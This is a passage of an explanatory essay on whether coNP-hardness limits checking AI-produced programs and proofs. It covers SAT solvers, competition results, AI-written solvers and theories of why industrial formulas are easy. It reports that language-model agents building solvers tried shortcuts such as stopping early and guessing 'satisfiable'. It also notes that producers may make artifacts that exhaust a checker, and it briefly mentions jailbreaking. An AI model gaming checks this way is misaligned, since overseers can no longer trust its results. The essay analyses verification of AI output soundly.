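# Does worst-case coNP hardness matter when approving AI outputs?

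## What does it mean that approving an artifact is coNP-hard?

Verification means showing that a program, a circuit, a neural network or a proof does what its specification demands. For many such artifacts, verification is coNP-hard, which means, roughly, that no known method does it quickly in every case. This is a result from computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. It matters for AI because AI systems now write programs and proofs, and somebody has to decide which ones to accept. Engineers have long relied on automatic checks of chips and software, some of them very large, so the theorem does not rule out relying on such checks to make that decision.

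The producer is the AI system that makes the artifact, together with its training and sampling procedure. A flaw is an input or run on which the artifact violates its specification. The checker is a program that looks for flaws or tries to prove there are none. The approver is the person or institution that decides what to do with the checker's answer.

### One flaw against all inputs

To prove that an artifact has a flaw, someone only needs to name an input that makes it fail, and anyone can then check by running the artifact on that input. No single input can prove that the artifact has no flaw, because that claim is about every input.

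The classes NP and coNP make this asymmetry exact. A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as n^2 or n^3. Theorists treat this as "fast", and P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some polynomial-time method solves. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that a polynomial-time program can confirm. "Does this artifact have a flaw?" is in NP whenever the artifact runs quickly and its result is easy to judge, because the flaw itself is the certificate. coNP contains the same questions with the answers swapped, so "Is this artifact free of flaws?" is in coNP. Many artifacts have short proofs of correctness, but nobody has shown that every correct artifact has one, and most theorists suspect that some don't.

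A small circuit shows the whole business. Suppose the specification is x XOR y, which is 1 when exactly one of the two bits is 1, and the producer submits the circuit (x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y). The artifact has a flaw if some values of x and y make the two outputs differ, so the checker receives this formula:

(x XOR y) XOR [(x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y)]

The XOR in the middle is 1 exactly when its two sides disagree, so an assignment that makes the formula true would be a flaw. There are four cases to try.

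| x | y | x XOR y | x OR y | x AND y | submitted circuit | outputs differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last column contains only zeros, so the formula is unsatisfiable and the circuit is correct. The table is a refutation, meaning a proof of unsatisfiability. If the producer had submitted x OR y, the circuit would have output 1 in the fourth row, where the specification requires 0, and that row alone would have proved the circuit incorrect.

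Now let x and y be 64 bits wide. The table grows to 2^128 rows, about 3.4 × 10^38, and a machine that tried a billion billion rows per second would need about eleven trillion years. The check can still be easy if there is a shortcut, and a hardness theorem is a statement about shortcuts. If the circuit treats each bit position separately, for example, the check splits into 64 copies of the little table above, 256 rows in all. A multiplier has just as many rows as the full table, but many of its output bits depend on a great many input bits at once, so the check doesn't split this way.

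### What the theorem claims

Hardness theorems rest on reductions, which are fast ways of solving one problem using a solver for another. *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures*, Cook's 1971 paper that founded the subject, says that problem S reduces to problem T if a machine can solve S in polynomial time when an oracle instantly answers its questions about T. Cook proved that every problem in NP reduces to recognizing tautologies, the propositional formulas that every assignment makes true. The proof encodes a computation as a formula, with variables that record, at each step, the symbol on each tape square, the machine's state and the position of its head. The formula is satisfiable exactly when the machine can accept its input. A formula is unsatisfiable exactly when its negation is a tautology, so Cook's theorem already concerned the absence of counterexamples.

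A problem is coNP-hard if every problem in coNP reduces to it. For circuits the argument takes three lines. Take any propositional formula, build it as a circuit, and let the specification be "the output is always 0". The circuit has no flaw exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. A fast method for approving all circuits would therefore be a fast method for deciding all formulas, and P would equal NP. That P and NP differ is a conjecture, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes as often regarded as the most fundamental in theoretical computer science. Nobody has proved it. (For running time the swap between NP and coNP makes no difference, because a program that decides one question decides the other by flipping its answer. The swap matters only for evidence.)

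Hardness here concerns the worst case, which is the longest time a method needs on any input of a given length. The theorem is that if P differs from NP, every polynomial-time checker fails on some artifacts, though different checkers may fail on different ones. Programs with no bound on their running time or memory raise the problem of undecidability instead, which means that no method answers every case correctly, however long it runs.

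The theorem doesn't identify which artifacts those are. After proving it, Cook examined the Davis–Putnam procedure, a predecessor of today's SAT solvers (programs that find a satisfying assignment of a formula or prove that there is none). He reported that he had not yet found a series of formulas for which the procedure needed more than polynomial time. He also noted that the problem is easy when each term of the tautology contains at most two literals (variables or their negations).

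Worst-case hardness implies little about how many inputs an algorithm gets wrong. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008), in *Average-Case Complexity*, note that if a problem is hard in the worst case, every efficient algorithm makes infinitely many mistakes. Hemaspaandra and Williams (2012), in *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms*, collect stronger results. If P differs from NP, no polynomial-time method for an NP-hard problem can limit its errors to polynomially many inputs at each length, even if it may answer "Don't Know" and those answers count as failures. But there are 2^n strings of length n, so more than polynomially many errors can still be a vanishing share of them. Hemaspaandra and Williams illustrate this with padding. If a long tail of ones is added to each input of an NP-complete problem, so that a question of about 100 bits becomes a string of about 10,000, the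 padded problem is still NP-complete. Yet a program that always answers "no" errs on at most about 2^100 of the 2^10,000 strings, because almost no string has the right form.

We also can't infer from coNP-hardness who would produce the hard artifacts. Bogdanov and Trevisan report that nobody has proved that if P differs from NP, then some problem in NP is hard on inputs that an efficient program can generate at random. They also report that some natural approaches to a proof cannot succeed unless other widely held conjectures are false.

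### A conclusion that overshoots

A worst-case bound does not show that a particular case is hard. Young (2026), in *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, asks whether an AI system can verify that it has correctly interpreted the rules that govern it. In the paper's model, a set of rules contains n ambiguous terms, each with two possible senses, and constraints on which senses can go together. The problem is to decide whether some choice of senses satisfies all the constraints. Young gives an example with three terms. "Helpful" means either giving users what they request or serving their best interests, "honest" means either stating no falsehoods or actively correcting misconceptions, and "privacy" means either not sharing data or not recording conversations. Giving users what they request is incompatible with not recording conversations, and correcting misconceptions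 requires serving users' best interests. Five of the eight combinations satisfy both constraints.

Young proves that the general problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard and lies in NP. The proof reduces 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem for formulas whose clauses have three literals each, to this problem. Variables become terms, "true" and "false" become the two senses, and clauses become constraints. The theorem is correct but not very surprising, since the model is more or less a restatement of 3-SAT.

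The practical conclusion, which Young calls a response-time heuristic, does not follow. Under this heuristic, a system that handles complex semantic questions at a speed people find acceptable "cannot be performing complete SSV" (semantic self-verification).

A worst-case lower bound doesn't set a minimum time for any particular set of rules. The three-term example can be settled almost instantly. Each of its constraints links only two terms, which is the easy case that Cook pointed out, so a program could settle rule sets of this kind quickly even with thousands of terms. Young already grants that the structure of the rules determines the difficulty by advising people to write rules that resemble Horn clauses (a restricted form of logic in which one conclusion triggers the next and no search is necessary).

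The conclusion also fails within the model itself. The theorem places the problem in NP, so a consistent choice of senses is a short certificate for a "yes" answer. A system that guesses such a choice, by luck or by training, can fully verify the answer by checking each constraint, in time proportional to the number of terms and constraints. Only a "no" requires ruling out every combination. A second problem in the paper, whether all consistent readings agree on the safety-critical terms, is closer to what an approver wants to know. That problem has a coNP part, and Young conjectures that it is complete for a class that combines NP and coNP.

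NP-hardness by itself doesn't imply exponential time either. That conclusion requires a further conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is also about the worst case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory* call it widely believed but open.

coNP-hardness implies a weaker claim. If P differs from NP, no system can answer every question of this kind both correctly and in polynomial time, so on some rule sets it must be slow, be wrong or give no answer. The paper's wording is inconsistent between the two claims. In the abstract on the proceedings' website, Young writes that any approach in which an AI system verifies its understanding of directives "faces this computational barrier", while the abstract in the paper itself has "may face".

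### Two meanings of "typical"

Young anticipates the objection that practical cases may be easier than the worst case, and replies that safety depends on the worst case because adversaries look for it. Young cites jailbreaking, the practice of finding prompts that make a language model break its rules, as evidence. But a jailbreak is an unusual input to the model, and whoever finds one can confirm it by running the model once. It is not evidence that the model would be hard to check. "Typical" can describe either the inputs to a model or the models being checked, and Young's reply conflates the two.

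For typical artifacts, the question is how often the checker finishes, which depends on the producer. Bogdanov and Trevisan make this precise by pairing a problem with a probability distribution over its instances, which are the inputs to the checker. "Fast on typical instances" is hard to define. A few very slow instances can make the average running time huge, while the median can be low even if the algorithm takes exponential time on 30% of its inputs. They favor a definition that goes back to Leonid Levin, which requires long runs to become rare at a steady rate: for inputs of size n, the probability of needing at least t steps must be at most p(n)/t^ε, for some polynomial p and some ε above zero. With ε = 1/2, for example, allowing 100 times as many steps cuts this bound on unfinished checks by a factor of ten.

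The other is a typical input given to the artifact. This sense concerns how often the artifact misbehaves in use, which depends on the users. How rarely an artifact fails is not evidence of how hard it is to check, or vice versa. Suppose a circuit computes the XOR of two 64-bit words correctly except on one pair. A trillion random tests would find that pair with a probability of about 3 in 10^27, but a SAT solver might find it at once if the circuit implements the exception as a plain comparison with a constant. An artifact can also be right on every input even though every checker anyone has tried has failed to verify it.

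### When the budget runs out

In practice a checker has a limited budget, so a check can end in three ways. The checker may return a flaw, which the approver can confirm by running the artifact. It may return a proof that there is no flaw. Or it may time out and return neither. Bogdanov and Trevisan call an algorithm "errorless" if it likewise returns either the right answer or a failure symbol. They show that having such an algorithm, with a budget that grows polynomially as the tolerated failure rate shrinks, is equivalent to being fast on typical instances in Levin's sense.

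The approver needs a rule for whether to approve or reject an artifact when the checker times out. Approving risks letting flawed artifacts through. Rejecting turns away artifacts that were fine, but it causes no false approvals as long as the checker's proofs are sound.

The hardness theorem implies that both rules get infinitely many cases wrong if P differs from NP. Suppose that a sound checker with a polynomial budget found the flaw in every flawed artifact. A timeout would then prove that the artifact was flawless, so the checker would in effect decide every case in polynomial time, which is impossible under that assumption. By the same argument, the checker cannot prove every flawless artifact correct. Allowing finitely many exceptions does not change either result, because a list of them could be built into the checker. Infinitely many flawed artifacts and infinitely many flawless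 ones therefore end in a timeout. How many of them a given producer submits depends partly on the rule, because accepting timeouts gives the producer a reason to make artifacts that exhaust the checker.

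## How well do solvers and model checkers do in industry?

coNP-hardness guarantees that some checks will time out, but it doesn't settle how many. For that we need measurements. Some of the best concern SAT solvers, because many other checkers translate their questions into propositional formulas and pass them to a SAT solver. In the main track of the 2025 SAT Competition, the winning solver settled about four formulas in five. The fraction for checks that engineers run at work could be quite different, because people choose the contest's formulas and engineers can change a design that is hard to verify.

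### How a solver refutes a formula

Most modern SAT solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). The solver receives a list of clauses, each of which joins some literals with OR, and it has to make every clause true at once. Take these four:

(a or b), (a or not b), (not a or c), (not a or not c)

The solver starts with a guess, called a decision. Suppose it sets a to 0. The clause (a or b) can now be true only if b is 1, so the solver sets b to 1 without guessing. But that makes (a or not b) false, which is a conflict.

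Next the solver traces the cause. It set b to 1 only because a was 0, so a = 0 is enough to produce the conflict. The solver therefore adds the clause (a) to the list. This learned clause follows from the first two, so adding it rules out no solutions.

The solver then undoes its guess. The learned clause forces a to be 1, (not a or c) forces c to be 1, and (not a or not c) is now false. This second conflict doesn't depend on any guess, so the formula is unsatisfiable. The solver needed one guess and one learned clause, whereas a truth table for three variables has eight rows. If the solver writes down its learned clauses in order, the list is a refutation that a separate program can check.

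Malik and Zhang (2009), in *Boolean Satisfiability from Theoretical Hardness to Practical Success*, give an example of learning in a formula so small that learning hardly matters. The solver guesses values for x1, x3, x2 and x7, in that order, and then hits a conflict caused by the combination x3 = 1, x7 = 1 and x8 = 0. It learns a clause that forbids this combination and goes back to the point just after it guessed x3, skipping the guess about x2, which had nothing to do with the conflict. It never tries the combination again, whatever values it later gives the other variables.

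In 2009, Malik and Zhang considered formulas with a million variables within reach of solvers. Such a formula has 2^1,000,000 possible assignments, and they estimate that a solver can visit about a billion (2^30) points of the search tree in a day. The solver therefore has to rule out almost all assignments without visiting them individually.

### From a formula to a running system

Unlike the XOR circuit in the previous section, which computes its output once, a processor or network protocol keeps running. It is flawed if it can reach a forbidden state, such as two devices writing to the same wire at once. A model checker is a program that decides whether a system can ever reach such a state.

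Bounded model checking turns part of this question into a single formula. It makes a separate copy of the system's variables for each moment, s0 for the start, s1 for the state after one step and so on up to sk, and joins the copies together:

Start(s0) AND Step(s0, s1) AND … AND Step(sk−1, sk) AND [Bad(s0) OR … OR Bad(sk)]

Start holds for the states in which the system may begin, Step holds for two states if the system can move from the first to the second, and Bad holds for forbidden states. An assignment that satisfies the formula describes a run that reaches a forbidden state. If the formula is unsatisfiable, no run reaches one within k steps. The formulas get big quickly. A design with 10,000 bits of memory, unrolled for 100 steps, has over a million variables, not counting those for the logic gates.

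Bounded model checking was an early success for CDCL solvers. Around 2000, they solved formulas from it with tens of thousands of variables up to a hundred times faster than any other approach.

A refutation for k = 100 does not cover step 101. Malik and Zhang report that engineers often accept this limit, checking whether a system responds to a request within k clock cycles rather than whether it eventually responds. Whether an approver can accept the limit too depends on how long the artifact will run and what happens if it fails after step k.

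To prove a property for all steps, a checker needs an inductive invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. A longer formula is not enough. Suppose a three-bit counter starts at 0 and adds 2 at each step, so that it cycles through 0, 2, 4 and 6. The value 7 is forbidden. "The lowest bit is 0" is an inductive invariant, because it is true at the start and adding 2 never changes the lowest bit. The lowest bit of 7 is 1, so the counter never reaches 7. Checking an inductive invariant takes only formulas about single states and single steps.

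Aaron Bradley's IC3 algorithm, published in 2011, and its descendants search for such invariants by working backward from the forbidden states. In the example, only state 5 leads to 7, so the checker uses a SAT solver to test whether the counter could be at 5 after a given small number of steps. If it could not, the checker looks for a simpler and broader fact than "the state is not 5", such as "the lowest bit is 0". It keeps a list of such facts for each number of steps. When the lists for two successive numbers of steps match, the facts hold after any number of steps and the proof is complete. On harder systems, the checker may instead find a real run to a forbidden state, or time out while the lists keep growing.

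### The competition figures

Since 2002 the SAT community has held regular contests that compare solvers on the same formulas and the same machines. The main track of the 2025 contest, for sequential solvers, used 400 formulas with a limit of 5,000 seconds each (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025, *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*). A claim that a formula was unsatisfiable counted only if the solver supplied a proof and a proof checker accepted it within 45,000 seconds. A parallel track had a limit of 1,000 seconds.

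| Solver | Track | Satisfied | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AE-Kissat-MAB (1st) | main, 5,000 s | 173 | 154 | 73 |
| Kissat-public (2nd) | main, 5,000 s | 163 | 158 | 79 |
| MallobSat (1st) | parallel, 1,000 s | 169 | 168 | 63 |

The winner of the main track thus satisfied 43% of the formulas, refuted 38.5% and left 18% unsolved. If each formula had encoded "this artifact has a flaw", these results would have been flaws found, proofs of correctness and timeouts, respectively. But the shares can't be read as success rates for verification, because the contest's formulas come from mathematics and puzzles as well as from engineering.

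More hardware helps less than one might hope. MallobSat, running in parallel, settled only ten more formulas than the sequential winner, although it also had a fifth of the time. The figures for 2026 follow the same pattern. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by a research group that entered the parallel contest and won it, gives these counts:

- 276 formulas for the best sequential solver in 5,000 seconds
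- 300 for the group's own solver on 32 cores in 1,000 seconds
- 301 for the same solver on 800 cores in 200 seconds

The last of these runs used up to five times as much total processor time per formula as the one before it and settled one more formula. The time limits differ, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of extra cores. SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* announced a set of 300 to 600 formulas, so 276 is between 46% and about 92% of the set.

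Requiring certificates can also make solvers perform worse. The 2026 rules require a proof from every solver in the main track, but in the parallel track they require evidence only for satisfiable formulas. SAtRes reports that a version of its solver entered with proof checking during the run did significantly worse overall. An approver who wants a certificate with every "no flaw" should therefore expect more timeouts than they would predict from the best parallel counts.

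### Solvers written by AI agents

AI systems may also improve the checkers. The best-known attempt is SATLUTION, which Yu, Liang and colleagues built at the chip company NVIDIA (*Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, 2025). They gave language models the source code of five solvers from the 2024 contest. One model planned changes and another edited the code, over 70 rounds. Each new solver had to pass correctness tests before a cluster of 800 processor nodes timed it on the contest's 400 formulas.

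Yu and colleagues then tested the resulting solvers on the 2025 formulas, which they had not used during development. The three best versions settled 347, 345 and 344 of them. AE-Kissat-MAB settled 334 and Kissat-public 331, slightly more than in the official contest because the hardware was different. These are NVIDIA's own runs, not contest entries, but all the solvers ran on the same machines. The best version's lead of 13 formulas over AE-Kissat-MAB is larger than the gap between first and second place.

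SATLUTION beat the 2025 winners, but the paper is wrong to call both of those solvers "human-designed". *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026) points out that AE-Kissat-MAB was produced by a method that uses language models to optimize an existing solver. Kissat-public is probably the fairer human baseline, and SATLUTION's best version beats it by 16 formulas. That version also started from human-written code and still left 53 formulas unsolved.

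Green and colleagues had a coding agent write a new solver for each of 189 families of formulas, each with a common origin. The agent saw 80% of a family's formulas, and the researchers tested the solver on the rest with a limit of 600 seconds. They compared it with whichever of the last four contest winners had done best on the formulas the agent saw. The new solver was better on 121 of the 189 families. Its score, which combines running time with a penalty for timeouts, was on average 12 times better, or five times better including the time to check its answers. Each solver cost about $37.

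Many of these specialists don't search in the usual way. One detects formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and proves them unsatisfiable by counting, because the board has too few rows for the rooks. A general solver has to find the contradiction from the clauses alone, without any information about the board. The specialist's advantage can disappear when the formulas change. One specialist had never encountered a formula from its family with renamed variables and reordered clauses, and it scored 10,000 times worse than the baseline on a test set that included one.

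Green and colleagues also write that an earlier version of their approach, a general solver assembled from over a hundred specialists, won "the SAT track" of the 2026 competition. Their table lists a different solver, satsuma-iter+kissat, as the overall winner, so they presumably mean the ranking on satisfiable formulas. In verification, solving those formulas means finding flaws, not proving that there are none. The competition's rules also put AI-generated solvers in separate sub-tracks and bar them from the regular prizes.

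Results are more modest when language models change less of the solver. AutoSAT (Sun and colleagues, 2026) lets them rewrite only the heuristics inside a CDCL solver. It beat MiniSat, an older solver, on 12 of 19 sets of formulas but beat Kissat on only four.

An approver doesn't need to trust the code of such a solver, because its answers come with evidence. This matters because the code can give wrong answers. When Yu and colleagues ran the agents without a set of hand-written rules, the agents tried shortcuts such as stopping early and predicting that a formula was satisfiable. In one specialist solver from Green and colleagues, a bug could drop a minus sign when a very long clause crossed the edge of a memory buffer, which turned "not x" into "x". The solver was then working on a different formula, and the proof-checking tools rejected its result.

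### Solvers inside working tools

Contests test solvers on their own, but engineers mostly use them inside other tools. Green and colleagues extracted formulas from five systems in practical use. Two came from chip design, OpenTitan (an open-source security chip) and ORFS (an open-source design flow), where the solver checks that two circuits are equivalent. Two were software model checkers, CBMC for C programs and Kani for Rust programs. The fifth was Conda, a package manager that has to find compatible versions of software libraries.

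The specialist solvers did well on the extracted formulas, but when run inside the tools on new targets, they beat the existing solvers only on the two chip-design systems. Some of the reasons have little to do with how hard the formulas are. CBMC and Kani keep a solver running across a series of related questions so that it can reuse what it has learned, which the specialist solvers could not do. Conda can use a solver that works directly on package versions, without translating the problem into SAT.

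Many working tools accept the solver's answer without a proof, whereas specialists always spend time producing one. This should worry an approver more than it worries a programmer. Skipping the proof makes a tool faster, but its "no flaw" is then only as reliable as the solver's code. A wrong "satisfiable" is easy to expose, but a wrong "unsatisfiable" looks exactly like a right one and leads to a false approval.

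### Is SAT easy in practice?

People who build solvers tend to regard worst-case theory as irrelevant. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist who works on logic and verification, complained in 2014 that theory did little to explain why solvers succeed in practice. According to *SAT Solvers* (Lipton, 2009), Ed Clarke, who shared a Turing Award for his work on model checking, was among those at a workshop who described every SAT instance that comes up "naturally" as easy for their solvers.

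Clarke's claim is too strong if taken literally. In 2025 the contest's best sequential solver failed on 73 of 400 formulas, and some of those surely arose naturally. But Clarke was probably thinking of the hardware designs he worked with, and the contest results don't refute his claim about those.

Lipton also gives a reply from Paul Beame, a complexity theorist who is skeptical of Clarke's claim. Beame points out that before SAT solvers became good, people in verification had been working on problems from PSPACE, a class that contains both NP and coNP and is thought to be larger, so SAT was bound to look easy by comparison. His more serious complaint is that nobody understands what makes a solver fail. A tool that usually finishes in a second but occasionally runs for a week is hard to plan around, and an approver can't tell in advance which artifacts will cause timeouts.

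Malik and Zhang take the practical side of this argument, but they state the condition it depends on. They write that SAT solvers exploit "the non-adversarial nature of practical instances". For example, nobody designs a memory controller to be hard to verify. Malik and Zhang offer no measurement for this, and the structural reasons why such instances are easier are a separate matter, but their remark helps explain why industrial instances are easy.

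AES, a standard encryption cipher, has a compact and very regular hardware circuit, and one can write "find the key that produced this ciphertext from this message" as a SAT formula. Lipton notes that, according to folklore and published papers, SAT solvers do not break such systems. The formula has plenty of structure and comes from a widely used circuit, but it differs from other industrial formulas because the cipher's designers intended the question to be hard. Whether somebody wanted a formula to be hard therefore seems a more useful predictor of a solver's success than whether the formula came from industry.

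### How much is selection?

Another possible explanation for the success stories is that we mostly hear about the formulas solvers can handle. For contests this is partly true by design. The SAT Competition requires each team to submit 20 new formulas, and at least ten must be neither too easy (MiniSat solves them within a minute) nor too hard (the team's own solver fails to solve them within an hour).

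This filter excludes many formulas that no current solver can solve, which makes solvers look more successful than they are. It also excludes routine formulas, which may well make up most industrial work, so the contest could just as easily understate how often solvers succeed in practice. CRIL's *Benchmarks selection* explains that the organizers of a related contest, for formulas made of linear inequalities over variables that are 0 or 1, limited the number of easy instances in 2026 because solvers had finished so many of them almost immediately the year before.

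The choice of formulas strongly affected the 2025 result. Of the 400 formulas that Codel and colleagues list, 62 had no known answer when the organizers chose them, and 40 of those came from a group of 116 old submissions that no earlier contest had used. If the organizers had left out the 62, the winner would have solved between 265 and 323 of the remaining 338, or up to 96%. The familiar "four in five" therefore partly reflects how many open problems the organizers wanted in the set.

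Selection in the workplace is harder to document. Lipton passes on a suggestion from Suresh Venkatasubramanian, another theorist, that a hardware designer at a company like Intel may keep refining a design until the SAT solver can verify it. Designs that defeat the solver would then never reach production, and the ones that remain would look easy. This is a plausible conjecture. The closest thing to testimony concerns a related task, routing wires on a chip. A commenter on Lipton's post writes that engineers design the previous stage, component placement, partly to make routing easier.

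In the same discussion, however, Beame comments that in common experience correct systems are usually easy to verify and buggy ones cause the trouble, so difficulty is itself a hint of a bug. If he is right, a timeout is mild evidence of a flaw, and an approver who accepts outputs whose checks time out will find more flaws among them than the overall flaw rate suggests. He adds that giving up on the hard cases is not acceptable, because somebody has to find those bugs.

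If engineers do rework their designs until a checker can prove them correct, the designs are still correct. But the checker's success on them is then weaker evidence that it will succeed on artifacts whose producers have not adapted to it, or have adapted to it for some other purpose.

Some families of problems stay hard for solvers, and multipliers are the standard example in hardware. When two correct multipliers add up their intermediate results in quite different orders, the circuits have few matching internal points from which a solver can build a short proof. Chips still need multipliers, so verification engineers use algebraic methods or break the proof up by hand.

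XOR constraints show that the difficulty can come from the solving method rather than the problem. Green and colleagues note that CDCL can need exponentially long refutations for them, while Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving systems of linear equations, solves them in polynomial time. On one family of parity formulas, their specialized solver scored about 323,000 times better than the best general solver, even with the time for checking proofs included. Specialized methods have also helped with symmetry, which Beame named in 2009 as a common reason for solvers to fail. SAtRes credits part of its 2026 result to Satsuma, a tool that detects symmetries in a formula and removes redundant cases before the search begins.

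A timeout from one solver is weak evidence that an artifact is inherently hard to verify. To find out how often industrial checks fail, someone would have to count every check an engineering team starts, including those that time out and lead to a redesign. Solver contests can't provide this count because their organizers receive only the formulas that people choose to submit.

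## Why are industrial instances easier than the worst case?

The field has no accepted explanation. Researchers have proposed several properties that might make industrial formulas easy. A convincing one would have to guarantee that a solver finishes quickly, and also be present in the formulas that solvers do finish quickly. Li, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas*, knew of no property that met both conditions on a large share of industrial formulas. The proofdoor, a property proposed in 2026, comes closer, but so far the evidence for it is a correlation within one kind of hardware check.

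If we knew which property makes checks easy, an approver could measure it on a new producer's artifacts before relying on a checker.

Hemaspaandra and Williams want questions about real-world instances that theorists can study and experiments can settle, and the claim that industrial formulas have "structure" is too vague for that. A more precise claim is that these formulas are compressible, meaning that a short description is enough to write them out. For example, a circuit unrolled for 100 steps may have millions of clauses, but the circuit and the number 100 determine all of them. Compressibility alone doesn't explain why industrial formulas are easier, though, because some very hard formulas compress even better. The pigeonhole formula, which encodes the false claim that t + 1 pigeons fit into t holes with one pigeon per hole, is completely determined by t, yet CDCL needs exponentially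 many steps to refute it.

CDCL solvers fail on pigeonhole formulas because they rely on resolution, a rule that takes two clauses such as (v or w) and (not v or u) and infers (w or u). A solver derives all its learned clauses with this rule, so its run on an unsatisfiable formula can't be shorter than the shortest resolution refutation. Every resolution refutation of a pigeonhole formula is exponentially long. Theorems like this explain some solver failures very well, but they don't explain why solvers succeed on other formulas.

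### Treewidth and backdoors

Treewidth measures how close a graph is to being a tree. A formula's graph has a point for each variable and a line joining any two variables that share a clause. Treewidth is defined by covering this graph with overlapping groups of variables, arranged in a tree, so that every joined pair lies together in some group and the groups containing any one variable form a connected part of the tree. The treewidth is the size of the largest group, minus one, in the arrangement that makes this size smallest. Pathwidth is the same measure with the groups arranged in a line.

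Suppose a formula has 1,000 variables and each clause links one variable to the next. The groups {x1, x2}, {x2, x3} and so on give a width of 1. A program can work along this chain while storing only which values of the current variable are still possible. In general, given the groups, a program can decide whether a formula is satisfiable in time that grows exponentially with the treewidth but only linearly with the formula's length.

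This guarantee applies to algorithms that work through such groups. CDCL doesn't, so the guarantee can't explain its success, as Mull, Fremont and Seshia point out in *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (2016). Li and colleagues also cite studies in which some easy industrial formulas had large treewidth and treewidth correlated poorly with solving time.

Papers disagree on whether the width is small for bounded model checking. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors*, call it small, while Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026), in *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers*, give these formulas as an example of large width. Both are probably right, in different senses. Unrolling a design for more steps makes the formula longer but keeps the width constant. But if the design has thousands of bits of memory, that constant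 may be in the thousands, which is far too large for an exponent.

Ryan Williams, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman proposed another property in *Backdoors to Typical Case Complexity* (2003). A backdoor is a set of variables that, once assigned values, lets simplification settle the rest of the formula without search. To refute a formula this way, simplification has to succeed for every combination of those values. If 20 variables form such a backdoor, about a million quick checks (2^20) settle the formula, even if it has a million variables. But those 20 variables aren't known in advance, and there are about 4 × 10^101 ways to choose 20 from a million.

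Measuring backdoors is also hard, so experiments on them have been limited. Mull and colleagues doubt that the formulas tested represent large industrial ones. Singh and colleagues report that industrial formulas often have large backdoors, and that backdoor size correlates only weakly with CDCL's running time.

A related idea, the backbone, is the set of variables that have the same value in every satisfying assignment. It can't explain quick proofs of correctness, because an unsatisfiable formula has no satisfying assignments.

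### Communities of variables

In many industrial formulas, the variables fall into communities, with many clauses inside each community and few between them. The usual measure is modularity. For a given division into communities, it is the sum, over all communities, of

(share of the graph's joins that lie inside the community) − (share of all join ends that belong to the community)²

The second term is roughly what the first would be if the joins were random. Ten separate communities of equal size each contribute 1/10 − 1/100, for a total of 0.9. Putting everything into one community gives 1 − 1 = 0. A formula's modularity is the highest value any division gives.

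*Community Structure in Industrial SAT Instances* (Ansótegui, Bonet and colleagues, 2016) reports high modularity in most industrial formulas and very low modularity in random ones. Other researchers found that modularity correlates with solving time. Ansótegui and colleagues also found that learned clauses usually join variables from different communities, so the solver tends to destroy the original division into communities as it works. This complicates the idea that the solver deals with one community at a time.

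However, Mull and colleagues prove that high modularity doesn't guarantee a formula is easy to solve. They take any formula and add a new variable x, then add the clause (x or y or z) for every pair of old variables y and z. Setting x to 1 makes all the new clauses true, so the new formula is satisfiable exactly when the old one was. Every variable now shares a clause with every other. They then make ten copies with different variable names, which form ten dense communities with no links between them. The combined formula has a modularity of at least 0.9. A fast method for formulas with high modularity could therefore be used to solve any formula quickly.

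This is only a worst-case argument, and nobody would build such a formula in practice. The paper's second result is more troubling because it concerns a random generator that other researchers designed to imitate industrial formulas. The generator divides n variables into c communities and places each clause inside one community with probability p, and otherwise across different communities. The expected modularity is at least p − 1/c, so it can be made arbitrarily high. Mull and colleagues proved that if c grows more slowly than n^(1/10) and the number of clauses is proportional to n, almost all the unsatisfiable formulas from this generator need exponentially long resolution refutations. CDCL therefore takes exponential time on these formulas, whatever heuristics it uses.

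They also ran MiniSat on formulas with more communities than the proof covers, all with an expected modularity of at least 0.8. The running time still grew exponentially with community size, but the total number of variables mattered much less. At about 270 variables per community, formulas with 165,000 variables took only about three times as long as formulas with 3,000.

So communities may help a great deal without making a formula easy in the theoretical sense. Mull and colleagues note that such structure could, for example, reduce the time from 2^(n^(1/2)) to 2^(n^(1/4)), which still grows faster than any polynomial. With 10,000 variables, that would cut 2^100 steps to 2^10, or about a thousand, which is fast enough in practice. The proof also fails for very small communities, because with enough of them, one is likely to contain a contradiction that is easy to refute.

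Li and colleagues tried to repair the idea by repeatedly dividing each community into smaller ones until no further division raised the modularity. They reasoned that people tend to build systems from parts within parts, and that formulas about those systems should have the same structure. They measured 49 properties, most of them features of this hierarchy, on formulas from a collection of 10,869. A program using these properties could distinguish verification formulas from random, cryptographic and other kinds with about 99% accuracy. The properties also correlated with solving time.

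They then generated formulas in which they could change one feature at a time, and found that small changes could greatly increase the solving time. Increasing the smallest communities from 15 variables to 20 raised it from about five seconds to more than the 5,000-second timeout. Adding a fifth level to a four-level hierarchy raised it from 0.03 seconds to more than the same limit.

Known proofs that a formula needs long resolution refutations rely on expanders, which are graphs that can't be split into two large parts without cutting many connections. Li and colleagues proved that if the hierarchy isn't too deep and has few connections between communities, the formula's graph contains no large expander. This removes the usual reason for hardness, but it doesn't prove that the formula is easy. The paper also constructs hard formulas with good values for several of these measures, although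 it calls them "highly contrived".

### Proofdoors

The properties above describe a formula's graph, which ignores whether a variable is negated. Proofdoors instead describe how a refutation could proceed. Singh and colleagues split the formula into chunks and link them with short summaries of what the earlier chunks imply.

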